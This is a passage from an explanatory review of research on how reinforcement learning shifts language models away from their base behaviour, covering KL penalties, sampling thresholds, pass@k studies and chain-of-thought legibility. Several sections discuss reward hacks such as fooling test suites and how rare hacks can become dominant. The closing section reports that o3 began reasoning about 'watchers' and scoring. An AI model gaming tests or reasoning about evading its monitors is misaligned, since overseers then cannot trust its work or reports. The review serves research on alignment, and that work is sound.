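Group size also mattered, even when the total number of attempts stayed the same. With the right switch at its most frequent, only 3 of 10 runs with groups of 64 learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain this by counting successful groups. A group needs only one attempt that switches at the right moment and wins, and a second such attempt adds little. If a single attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one with probability

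1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Adding up this probability for every group in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the team could calculate from the base model before RL began. A run's chance of learning the switch was about 10% when this number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and about 90% when it was 80.

This count also explains the 90 failed runs, which were too short for the rare switch to succeed often enough. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the same calculation predicts that half of all runs would succeed with about 40 times the original number of attempts. The sampling barrier thus increases the number of attempts needed to find a rare behavior, and a developer with enough computing power can get past it without meaning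 to.

If the same threshold applied to a hack that a model tries once in a million attempts, the hack would have an even chance of taking hold after about 35 million attempts. The threshold is specific to this game and training method, so the figure is only an illustration. But the successes can come from different problems. In the game, RL taught the models the general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one failed. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. A general way of fooling software tests could similarly accumulate successes across thousands of programming problems, then appear on problems where the model had never tried it.

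The team repeated the tests with twelve changes to the training method. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, far above the usual 0.04, multiplied the number of successful groups needed by only about 1.5. Dividing the advantages by their spread, as standard GRPO does, had a similar effect on its own, but a run that combined it with the penalty needed about as many successful groups as a run with neither. Lowering the learning rate had a bigger effect than the penalty. In this world, then, most of the resistance to a rare action came from sampling, and even a strong penalty added little.

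Two other results suggest that a run can make progress on a rare behavior long before anyone would notice. When the team split a training run into eight shorter ones that each restarted from the base model, RL learned the switch in 3 of 10 cases instead of 9 of 10, because restarting discarded the small gains each run had made. Among runs with groups of 256, showing the models 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number that learned the switch from 1 of 10 to all 10.

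The largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters, and its environment contained only one kind of decision. Size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but a large language model has learned many more strategies, and some of them may share less internal computation than the nine kinds of obstacle did.

### The nearest solution that works

A second line of work measures how far RL moves larger models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used RL to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there was no KL term. They trained other copies on the same tasks with supervised fine-tuning. As the RL models improved at a new task, their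 scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. The supervised models reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost some of their other abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL trains a model on its own attempts and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference keeps RL close to the base model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry questions. At the same accuracy, models trained on their own fresh attempts stayed closer to the base model whether or not they also learned from wrong answers, so the cause was training on the model's own attempts (on-policy training).

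Their explanation treats each RL step as a kind of filtering, in which the model produces attempts, training discards the failures, and the model moves toward what remains. Discarding a policy's failures gives the filtered model described earlier, which has the smallest KL divergence from that policy of all policies that always pass. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-passing policy nearest to the starting model. They call this principle "RL's Razor". It would mean that RL without a penalty reaches the same policy as RL with a very weak textbook penalty.

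The proof assumes a pass/fail reward and a family of policies with a convenient mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that each step moves the policy nearly all the way to the filtered distribution, whereas a real training step moves it only a little. With small steps, a passing reply that is already common turns up more often and gains more from training, so it can displace a rarer reply that earns the same reward. RL can then lose good answers and end up further from its starting point than the theorem predicts.

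Even where the theorem holds, the nearest policy that always passes may pass mostly by hacking. This happens if hacks outnumber honest passes at the start of training, as they can on very hard problems.

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They began with a toy task in which a small network labels handwritten digits, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. A single curve based on KL divergence fitted both RL and supervised training, and it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a curve of the same type accounted for 71 percent.

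The toy task also showed that RL's advantage came from the solution it reached. The researchers calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original network, then trained a network on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. That network forgot even less than the ones trained with RL.

Both fits use KL(base ‖ tuned), with the base model first. The KL penalty and the theorem use the opposite direction, which gives very different values for rare behavior. If training raises a behavior's frequency from one in a million replies to half of them, the divergence is 6.2 nats in the penalty's direction and 0.69 nats with the base model first. If the behavior had originally been a million times rarer still, the first figure would rise to 13.1 nats and the second would remain 0.69. The measure that best predicted forgetting therefore barely depends on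 how unusual a new behavior is.

The choice of KL direction made little difference for predicting forgetting, since the direction used in the penalty had an R² of 0.93 in the toy task. But a model can keep its old abilities and still acquire a strange new habit. *RL's Razor* supports the second premise of the brake argument, that fine-tuning leaves a model near its base. It gives much less support to the third, because its experiments didn't measure whether rare behaviors had become common.

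### A few tokens and a few features

Studies of individual tokens also find that RL leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 before and after RLVR, at every position in the trained models' answers to problems from a mathematics competition. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, more than 83 percent of positions showed almost no change. After training with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method, more than 98 percent did.

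Where the probabilities changed, RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely. At those positions, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time. Only about 5 percent of these tokens had a probability below 1 percent under the base model, and with SimpleRL almost none did.

However, those few positions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Meng and colleagues generated an answer with one model but took the token from the other wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. The table shows their results for the 2024 competition problems.

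| Model writing most of the answer | Model choosing the other tokens | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | Under 8.5% |

The base model's substitute tokens mostly looked reasonable in context, but they still led the reasoning astray. A few changed tokens can therefore change a whole plan. The changes were largest on average near the beginning of an answer, where a model tends to settle on an approach. If an agent begins with "the quickest way to pass these tests", it may then continue much as the base model would from the same beginning.

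If a policy always took an option that the base model gives a 30 percent probability at each of 38 positions, the base model would write the same sequence less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. The plan itself is more common than that, because the base model could express it in many other words. In the competition problems, the base model already reached the right answer 8 percent of the time, so the successful approach wasn't rare. The swapping experiment shows that small edits can redirect a model, but here they redirected it toward something it could already do.

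In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern inside a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters as it learned mathematics through RL. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and from checkpoints saved throughout training, so that they could track the same 12,288 features. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the network's output. RL strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks around a formula, and weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problems.

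Steering the starting model with the strengthened features recovered around 80 percent of RL's gain, according to the team's summary. In the main experiment, steering did at least as well as RL, raising the share of answers that were both correct and wrapped in the required tags from 5 percent to 19 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the RL model.

Most of this gain came from formatting. When the team counted correct answers regardless of tags, the starting model scored 27.5 percent, the steered model 33 percent and the RL model 31 percent, with overlapping margins of error. The starting model had often found the answer but not formatted it as the grader required. This is good evidence that a short RL run can produce a large rise in reward with a shallow change, but weak evidence about runs that teach a model to do something difficult.

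Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers, regardless of tags, from 30 to 41 percent. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model relied on for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 36 to 24 percent, but forcing them on in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had added. Steering reproduced the change in format much better than the change in calculation.

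In one of the longer runs, replies to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to give only an answer in tags, and it still earned a high reward. On other mathematics tests, the same model wrote solutions of normal length, so measuring its drift only on those tests would have missed the change on the training problems.

Changes in weights are an even less reliable guide. Other researchers had reported that RL alters only a small part of a network's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own runs but traced it to a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. When they used a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and the models performed identically.

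### Which answers RL gains and loses

If RL can reinforce only what a model already tries, a trained model should solve few problems that its base model could never solve. Testing this takes more than one attempt per problem. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

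A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@100 of 63 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@k for a large k shows whether it can solve the problem at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and the second once in 10,000 attempts. Its average pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 percent, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to about 51 percent.

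Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when given many attempts. The trained models rarely solved a problem that the base model couldn't solve with enough samples. In a smaller test, Du and colleagues picked out 29 problems that a model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

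In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) examined how the losses happen. As they trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy kept improving, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the base model's. They found that learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. Most of the successful attempts come from problems the base model already solves often, so those problems dominate the updates, and the model starts applying the methods that work on them to problems where they don't work. Neither a KL penalty nor clipping prevented this.

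As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues concentrated training on problems that the base model seldom solves, which improved pass@k. Because the model finds few honest solutions to such problems, hacks can make up a larger share of the rewarded answers, so developers who train this way need graders that are harder to fool.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of gains and losses. They gave base and RL-trained models up to 16,384 attempts at each problem in mathematics, science, coding, logic and factual recall. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, kept access to 2,400 correct solutions, gained 36 and lost 163. On one set of competition problems, its base model solved 93 percent within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83 percent. ProRL's developers had used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference policy, so these results don't isolate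 the effect of sampling.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and with supervised fine-tuning. They then gave each version 256 attempts per problem on six tests. The DAPO version solved 48 problems that the base model hadn't and failed 112 that the base model had solved. For the supervised version, the counts were 101 and 50. Example solutions can show a model something it would never have tried, which on-policy RL can't do.

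This appears to conflict with *RL's Razor*, in which supervised training did the damage, but the two studies measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues looked at skills unrelated to the new task, while Wu and colleagues counted solutions to problems of the kind used in training. RL can leave a model's other abilities intact while narrowing the range of answers it gives on the trained task.

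Wu and colleagues also give a proof that reinforcement learning cannot reach a correct answer that has zero probability under the base model. Language models give every reply some probability, so the researchers extend the argument to replies too rare to appear in training. This version is much weaker. Its bound lets a reply's probability grow exponentially with the reply's length and the number of training steps, so it excludes very little for long replies. The proof also assumes that training directly benefits only the replies the model tries. In practice, one of the lock-and-key models broke that assumption by learning to use the hammer on an obstacle where it had never tried the hammer.

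When RL does find new solutions, it mostly seems to combine or reformat old ones. The gains Wu and colleagues observed came in tasks where the base model could already produce the parts of an answer but seldom put them together, or where it ignored the required format. An unusual plan could emerge in the same way if the base model can already produce each step.

Researchers still dispute how general the losses are, and ProRL reports that longer training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Another objection is that pass@k counts a correct final answer as a success even if the reasoning is faulty, which may sometimes happen when a base model gets thousands of attempts. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, RLVR looked better.

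For unusual behavior, the more serious problem is that 8,192 attempts are too few to measure very low probabilities. A solution that doesn't appear in any of them could still have a probability as high as about 1 in 2,700. An experiment of this size can't distinguish a plan that the base model would try once in 10,000 attempts from one it would try once in a trillion. A long training run might sample the first plan many times but would almost certainly never sample the second.

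## How far do models move when training is longer and the penalty is dropped?

The experiments in which models stayed close to their starting point during RL mostly used small models and short runs. Developers of large models now train for thousands of steps, often with a very weak KL penalty or none. Some also replace the reference policy during training, so the penalty no longer measures drift from the original model.

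### What developers do with the penalty now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they use KL penalties, so the evidence comes mainly from developers who release their models' weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has described its training in more detail than most, trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

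DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. It explained that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. In the last 400 steps, the penalty measured drift from a model that had already had 10,000 steps of RL.

DeepSeek also avoided the usual RLHF method of subtracting the penalty from the reward at each token. That method penalizes a reply's total divergence, which might discourage long reasoning but is an advantage for safety, because the total determines how common a rare behavior can become.

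*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's KL estimate so that its gradient points in the intended direction, and no longer divides rewards by their spread when computing the advantage. Both changes remove flaws that had weakened the penalty against rare behavior. But DeepSeek also found that some domains do better with a weaker penalty, and that mathematics can do better with none.

V3.2's training included another restraint on rare behavior. When the model generated its attempts, DeepSeek excluded the least likely tokens at each position so that training would not reinforce them. This blocks an act that depends on one very improbable token, but it doesn't block a strange plan made of ordinary steps, such as ten decisions, each with a probability of one half, that lead an agent to cheat on a test.

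*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, using RL settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. It then used KL divergence to merge more than ten of them into one model, minimizing a weighted sum of KL(π ‖ πᵢ), where π is the merged model and πᵢ is the i-th specialist. The divergence runs in the same direction as in the KL penalty, but each reference is a model that RL has already changed. Minimizing it therefore pulls the merged model toward whatever the specialists learned, including any unwanted behavior. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) kept the same general approach and attributed essentially all of its gains to larger and more varied sets of training tasks.

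Other developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, gives several examples, including the Kimi models from K2 to K3, whose recipes also have no reference policy. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL*, kept a penalty but made it ten times weaker than DeepSeek's. They noted the argument that the penalty should be removed because models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn to reason at length. They thought this applied mainly to base models and that a small penalty still helped a model that could already reason.

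| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | Balances exploration against stability |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Differs by domain, with little or none for some, such as mathematics | Better performance |
| NVIDIA's prolonged RL | 0.0001, with a new reference when progress stalls | Keeps answers varied and training stable |
| DAPO | 0 | Models diverge anyway as they learn long reasoning |
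| GLM-5 | 0 | Faster improvement |
| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | 0 | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward |

Coefficients this small barely limit a rare hack that earns more reward than honest attempts. Under the textbook formula with a coefficient of 0.001, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Under GRPO's original penalty, if a hack is the only way to earn reward and training finds it, it ends up in about 99.9 percent of replies.

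Lambert argues that the KL penalty matters less now because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. That is a good reason to expect less gibberish, but a weaker reason to expect fewer reward hacks, since the models that Golechha and colleagues trained learned to fool a test suite, which is a verifiable reward.

Developers have instead turned their attention to a different kind of drift. Training may change the model while an agent is still working on a long task, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities than the software used for training. The model then learns from attempts that its current version would not have made in the same way. In TMax, training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten. Several recent methods therefore ignore tokens whose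 probabilities differ too much between generation and training.

These methods keep a model close to the policy that produced its latest attempts, and that policy changes as the model trains. The methods can therefore be essential to training without preserving anything learned from human text. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training models from scratch using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the policy that had generated the attempts. Without the penalty, errors increased during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The models had not been trained on human text, so the penalty helped only by keeping the updates stable.

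### From coefficients to distance

A KL coefficient doesn't measure how far a model moved. Lambert shows a public training run in which OLMo-2-7B, an open model, was trained with GRPO directly from the base model, with no KL penalty. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbed while the divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. The run shows that drift need not keep growing without a penalty, which supports the second premise. But the shape of the curve doesn't show how much more likely rare behavior could have become, which depends on the total divergence per reply, measured in nats.

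We can calculate a minimum for R1-Zero from its competition scores, using the earlier bound on how much divergence a change in frequency requires. Raising the success rate from 15.6 to 77.9 percent takes at least

0.779 × ln(0.779/0.156) + 0.221 × ln(0.221/0.844) ≈ 0.96 nats

per reply, averaged over the problems. The true figure must be higher, because R1-Zero also learned to write much longer reasoning with more checking and backtracking. Even the minimum would leave room for a one-in-a-million behavior to reach about 9 percent of replies. A large gain in ability therefore doesn't require a large divergence, but it requires more than enough to permit a rare behavior to become common.

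### Why replacing the reference hides drift

Suppose a training run has several stages, and each stage reaches the best policy under its penalty. The first stage multiplies the original probability of every reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. If the developers then make this policy the new reference, the second stage multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After n stages, the policy is

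πₙ(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

where ρ is the original reference. This is the policy that one stage would have reached with a coefficient of β/n. Replacing the reference many times is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty, even though the coefficient in the training settings never changes.

Replacing the reference policy once can be enough to make a hack dominant. With a coefficient of 0.11, the textbook KL penalty limits a hack that starts at one in a million replies to 0.9 percent of replies when nothing else earns a reward. If the resulting policy becomes the reference for a second stage with the same coefficient, the hack reaches about 99 percent.

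A cap on divergence has the same weakness. In the next table, a behavior starts out occurring once in a million replies, and each stage can diverge by up to 0.1 nats from the one before it.

| Stage | Divergence from the previous stage | Highest possible rate | Divergence from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.1 nats |
| 2 | 0.1 nats | 8.7% | 0.9 nats |
| 3 | 0.1 nats | 24% | 2.7 nats |
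| 4 | 0.1 nats | 44% | 5.4 nats |
| 5 | 0.1 nats | 66% | 8.5 nats |

The five measurements add up to 0.5 nats, but the final policy is 8.5 nats from the original. With a fixed reference, a cap of 0.5 nats would have held the behavior to about 5 percent. The total exceeds the sum because the reference changes between stages, and the behavior becomes less unusual under each new one. By the fifth stage, the behavior already makes up 44 percent of the reference policy's replies, so making it more common adds little to the measured distance.

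The table gives the worst case. Real training pushes toward whatever earns reward, and its stages usually stop before reaching the optimum. But a developer who sees a small divergence at every stage can't conclude that the final model is near the base model. To check, they would have to keep the base model and use it to score the final model's replies.

### Three weeks of RL on a small model

NVIDIA's ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") project relied on these resets. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason like R1. Comparisons with this starting model, which was not strictly a base model, therefore leave out the drift from DeepSeek's training.

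Liu and colleagues describe eight successive training runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The runs used about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks of continuous training on 32 GPUs. The team drew 16 or 32 attempts per problem at a high sampling temperature, which makes the attempts more varied, and loosened the clipping so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could rise faster.

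At first, the KL penalty helped keep the model from settling on a narrow range of answers too early. But as the model moved further from the reference model, the penalty increasingly dominated the training signal and progress slowed. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), says that ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason.

The penalty can dominate even with a coefficient of 0.0001, probably because of how GRPO estimates the divergence. The estimate's resistance to making a token more common never exceeds the coefficient, but its pull toward a token that the policy has almost stopped using has no upper limit. If a token has become a million times less likely than it was under the reference, a coefficient of 0.0001 gives it a weight of about 100 whenever it appears. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates to these large weights. Such a penalty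 can make it harder for a model to lose old habits while doing almost nothing to stop it from acquiring new ones.

Near the end of the first run, the model's programming scores fell sharply. The researchers made the current model the new reference, cleared the optimizer's stored state and resumed training, and the scores recovered. They did the same later when progress stalled. In the third run, the model visibly drifted into strange behavior and began repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers corrected this by changing the reward to penalize replies that didn't end properly, instead of strengthening the KL penalty.

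The finished model improved by an average of 14.7 percent on mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had often put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags. On harder types of puzzle, including several games, the model often made no meaningful progress.

The ProRL paper describes tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made, and that the trained model solved every time. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), these gains were on two-dimensional letter puzzles, a kind of task the starting model did poorly on. If long training can produce strategies that the starting model never uses, a behavior's low starting probability gives less protection against it than it appears to in short runs.

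### Did ProRL learn anything new?

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on NVIDIA's report, tested the claim by giving the starting model far more attempts. On one hard type of graph-coloring puzzle, the starting model solved 12 percent of the problems on the first attempt and ProRL solved 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved them all. The same happened on eight other kinds of puzzle. On three kinds, including a different graph-coloring task, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. A second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model had failed, but it failed 175 that the starting model had solved.

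A smaller test also showed no new abilities. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from RL, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. After ordinary RLVR, the model solved 19, and none of these were among the ten that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result. They noted that 30 problems are few and that they hadn't tried ProRL's method, so the test doesn't show whether that method would have succeeded.

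*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tracks problems that a base model couldn't solve and finds that some become solvable during RLVR. The paper argues that earlier studies missed these gains because too much training on easy problems lowers pass@256 at the same time. Restricting training to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

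But a model can fail 256 attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem once in every 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 256, and about a 40 percent chance of succeeding in another 256 with no further training. A fair test of whether RL created an ability therefore has to give the base model a new set of attempts too.

*RL Grokking Recipe* uses a single family of puzzles to avoid the confusion of large, mixed training sets. RL in several stages raised the pass rate on those puzzles to 100 percent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by proposing that early training concentrates probability on answers that already work and longer training then spreads it to others. If so, short runs would make RL look more restrictive than it is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based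 LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as unresolved but suggests that new behavior is most likely near the limit of what the base model can already do.

Which side is right matters less for the KL argument than one might expect. Suppose a starting model fails a problem 1,000 times and the trained model always solves it. If the starting model had no chance of solving it, RL added a solution that the prior lacked. If it had a small chance, that chance was probably below 1 in 300, so RL made the solution at least 300 times more common, which takes at least 5.7 nats of KL divergence on that problem. In both cases, the solution became common despite its low starting probability.

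These solutions were correct answers to puzzles, which the developers wanted. Nobody in these studies measured whether an undesirable strategy had become common in the same way. The graders also rewarded these solutions directly, and an equally rare act that earned no extra reward would not have had that advantage. ProRL does show that a weak penalty with resets leaves room for large changes where the reward favors them.

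### Adding a penalty to a run that is getting worse

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can rescue a long training run that goes wrong by turning the penalty back on. The model had 7 billion parameters and was learning mathematics through DAPO. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on separate competition problems rose and then fell. The grader checked answers the same way throughout, so it had no obvious fault. The model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but failed elsewhere.

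The researchers resumed training from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, using it as the reference policy and trying four penalty coefficients. With coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, accuracy eventually declined again, though later than without a penalty. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed stable but didn't improve.

Huang and colleagues measured the divergence in both directions after 100 steps to understand the decline. Stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(π ‖ ρ), the direction they penalized, but had much less effect on KL(ρ ‖ π). We would expect this if the model were abandoning some of its methods and relying on a few it already used.

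A KL penalty in the usual direction does little to stop a model from collapsing onto a familiar shortcut. Suppose the reference uses four methods equally often, and training leaves the policy using one of them almost always and each of the others once in a million replies. The divergence in the penalized direction is only about 1.4 nats, because the reference already used that method often. In the opposite direction it is about 9 nats, because the policy almost never uses methods that made up three quarters of the reference's replies.

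Huang and colleagues also tried using the original base model as the reference, and they mention in a footnote, without figures, that performance deteriorated rapidly. Their reason for preferring the best checkpoint suggests an explanation. A penalty toward that checkpoint helps the model keep what it has learned. By that stage, much of the distance from the base model was useful learning, and a penalty toward the base model applied to that learning as well as to harmful drift, pulling the model back toward a weaker policy.

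One unquantified result on a single family of models is not strong evidence, but it suggests a practical problem with relying on KL regularization to keep behavior human-like. That requires a reference policy close to human text, and developers who want better performance have reason to choose a later checkpoint. The researchers' remedy was to include a correct answer from the reference policy in every group of attempts and to train on a mixture of the two policies. This kept accuracy rising for longer, and they too updated the reference periodically.

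### How much RL are developers doing?

The clearest published figure for a large model comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, whose developers used more than 10 percent as much computing power on post-training as on pretraining. That figure covers all of post-training, so RL's share is smaller by an unknown amount. DeepSeek also argued that too little investment in post-training was one reason open models had fallen behind closed ones. This suggests DeepSeek expected the leading closed labs to be spending more on post-training, but those labs have published little that would show whether they do.

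The number of attempts is more useful for judging which rare behaviors RL could have found. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every training step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would have appeared about five times.

If the threshold of about 35 successful groups from the lock-and-key games applied here, R1-Zero's run would have fallen well short of it, and a run ten times as long would have passed it. A one-in-a-trillion behavior would almost certainly not have appeared in either run. Longer training lets RL find rarer behaviors, but the range grows so gradually that RL still can't find the rarest ones unless the policy first moves toward them. ProRL's resets and V4's specialists make it easier for the policy to do this, because each new stage starts from what the previous one learned.

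### Learning with no human prior

Networks with random initial weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through RL alone, without human examples to start from. Their initial weights didn't favor human openings or human ideas about good positions, so a KL penalty toward the initial network would have pulled them toward random moves without making their play more human or better.

These systems are evidence against any general claim that RL can only bring out what a model already does. They are weaker evidence about language models, because games give a beginner much more to learn from. When two equally bad players play chess, one of them often wins, and the rules limit each player to a small set of legal moves. A random network choosing from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, so it would never earn its first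 reward.

Pretraining solves this problem by making useful answers common enough for RL to find. Language models therefore depend on human text at the start of RL in a way that chess programs don't, even without a KL penalty. This dependence weakens as training continues. Once a model reliably solves easy problems, training on its own successful attempts can help it solve harder ones, and developers can choose problems at the edge of its current ability. The model could then arrive at a strategy that no person would have used, by a series of steps that were each only slightly unusual for it at the time.

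## Has reinforcement learning moved written reasoning away from human language?

Drift from human language can be checked in a model's written chain of thought, which starts out as an imitation of people working through problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer, so two attempts with the same answer get the same reward even if one reasons in clear English and the other in nonsense. If models stay near human text even when the reward doesn't require it, their reasoning should stay readable.

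In several models, reinforcement learning has not moved written reasoning away from human language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. Claude models were notably easier to read than DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ, which often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave their final answers in coherent prose. On Jose's scale, where a higher score means less legible, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

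The coherent answers suggest that these models could still write ordinary prose. Some people who have read many chains of thought from open models doubt that the problem is as common as Jose's scores imply. R1's reasoning usually looked like normal English to them, and one of them tried and failed to reproduce the unintelligible examples.

### Mixed languages and odd words

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which had learned from text in both languages. When DeepSeek trained R1, it first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then added a language-consistency reward to RL. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

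DeepSeek tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, language mixing got steadily worse during training. The reward kept the language consistent and lowered coding scores slightly, while mathematics scores stayed about the same, so keeping to one language did little harm to performance, at least in a model of that size. Bilingual people also switch languages as they think, so the mixing is only weak evidence of a departure from human language.

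R1-Zero's reasoning also changed in ways that left it readable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

OpenAI's o3 produced much stranger text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Elsewhere, o3 repeated "disclaim" and "vantage" more than ten times before it wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and went back to the task. Across a test of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. A language-consistency reward would not have helped, because all of these words are English.

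A weak KL penalty would not have helped much either. If word frequencies under the reference policy are similar to those in web text, a word that has become 60,000 times more likely lowers the reward by about 11β each time it appears. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, that is about a hundredth of a point, compared with a full point for a correct answer. The penalty for repeating the word would be even smaller, because language models assign a higher probability to a word that has just appeared several times.

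Some of the changes in o3 were harder to notice because the text still looked like ordinary English. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied part of o3's RL training that came before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model, even when the task mentioned nothing of the kind. "Redwood", from the AI safety group Redwood Research, became a loose label for deception, evaluation or alignment. Finding these terms took extensive reading by hand, and someone who skimmed the text could easily misread it.

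### Reasoning in the models of 2026

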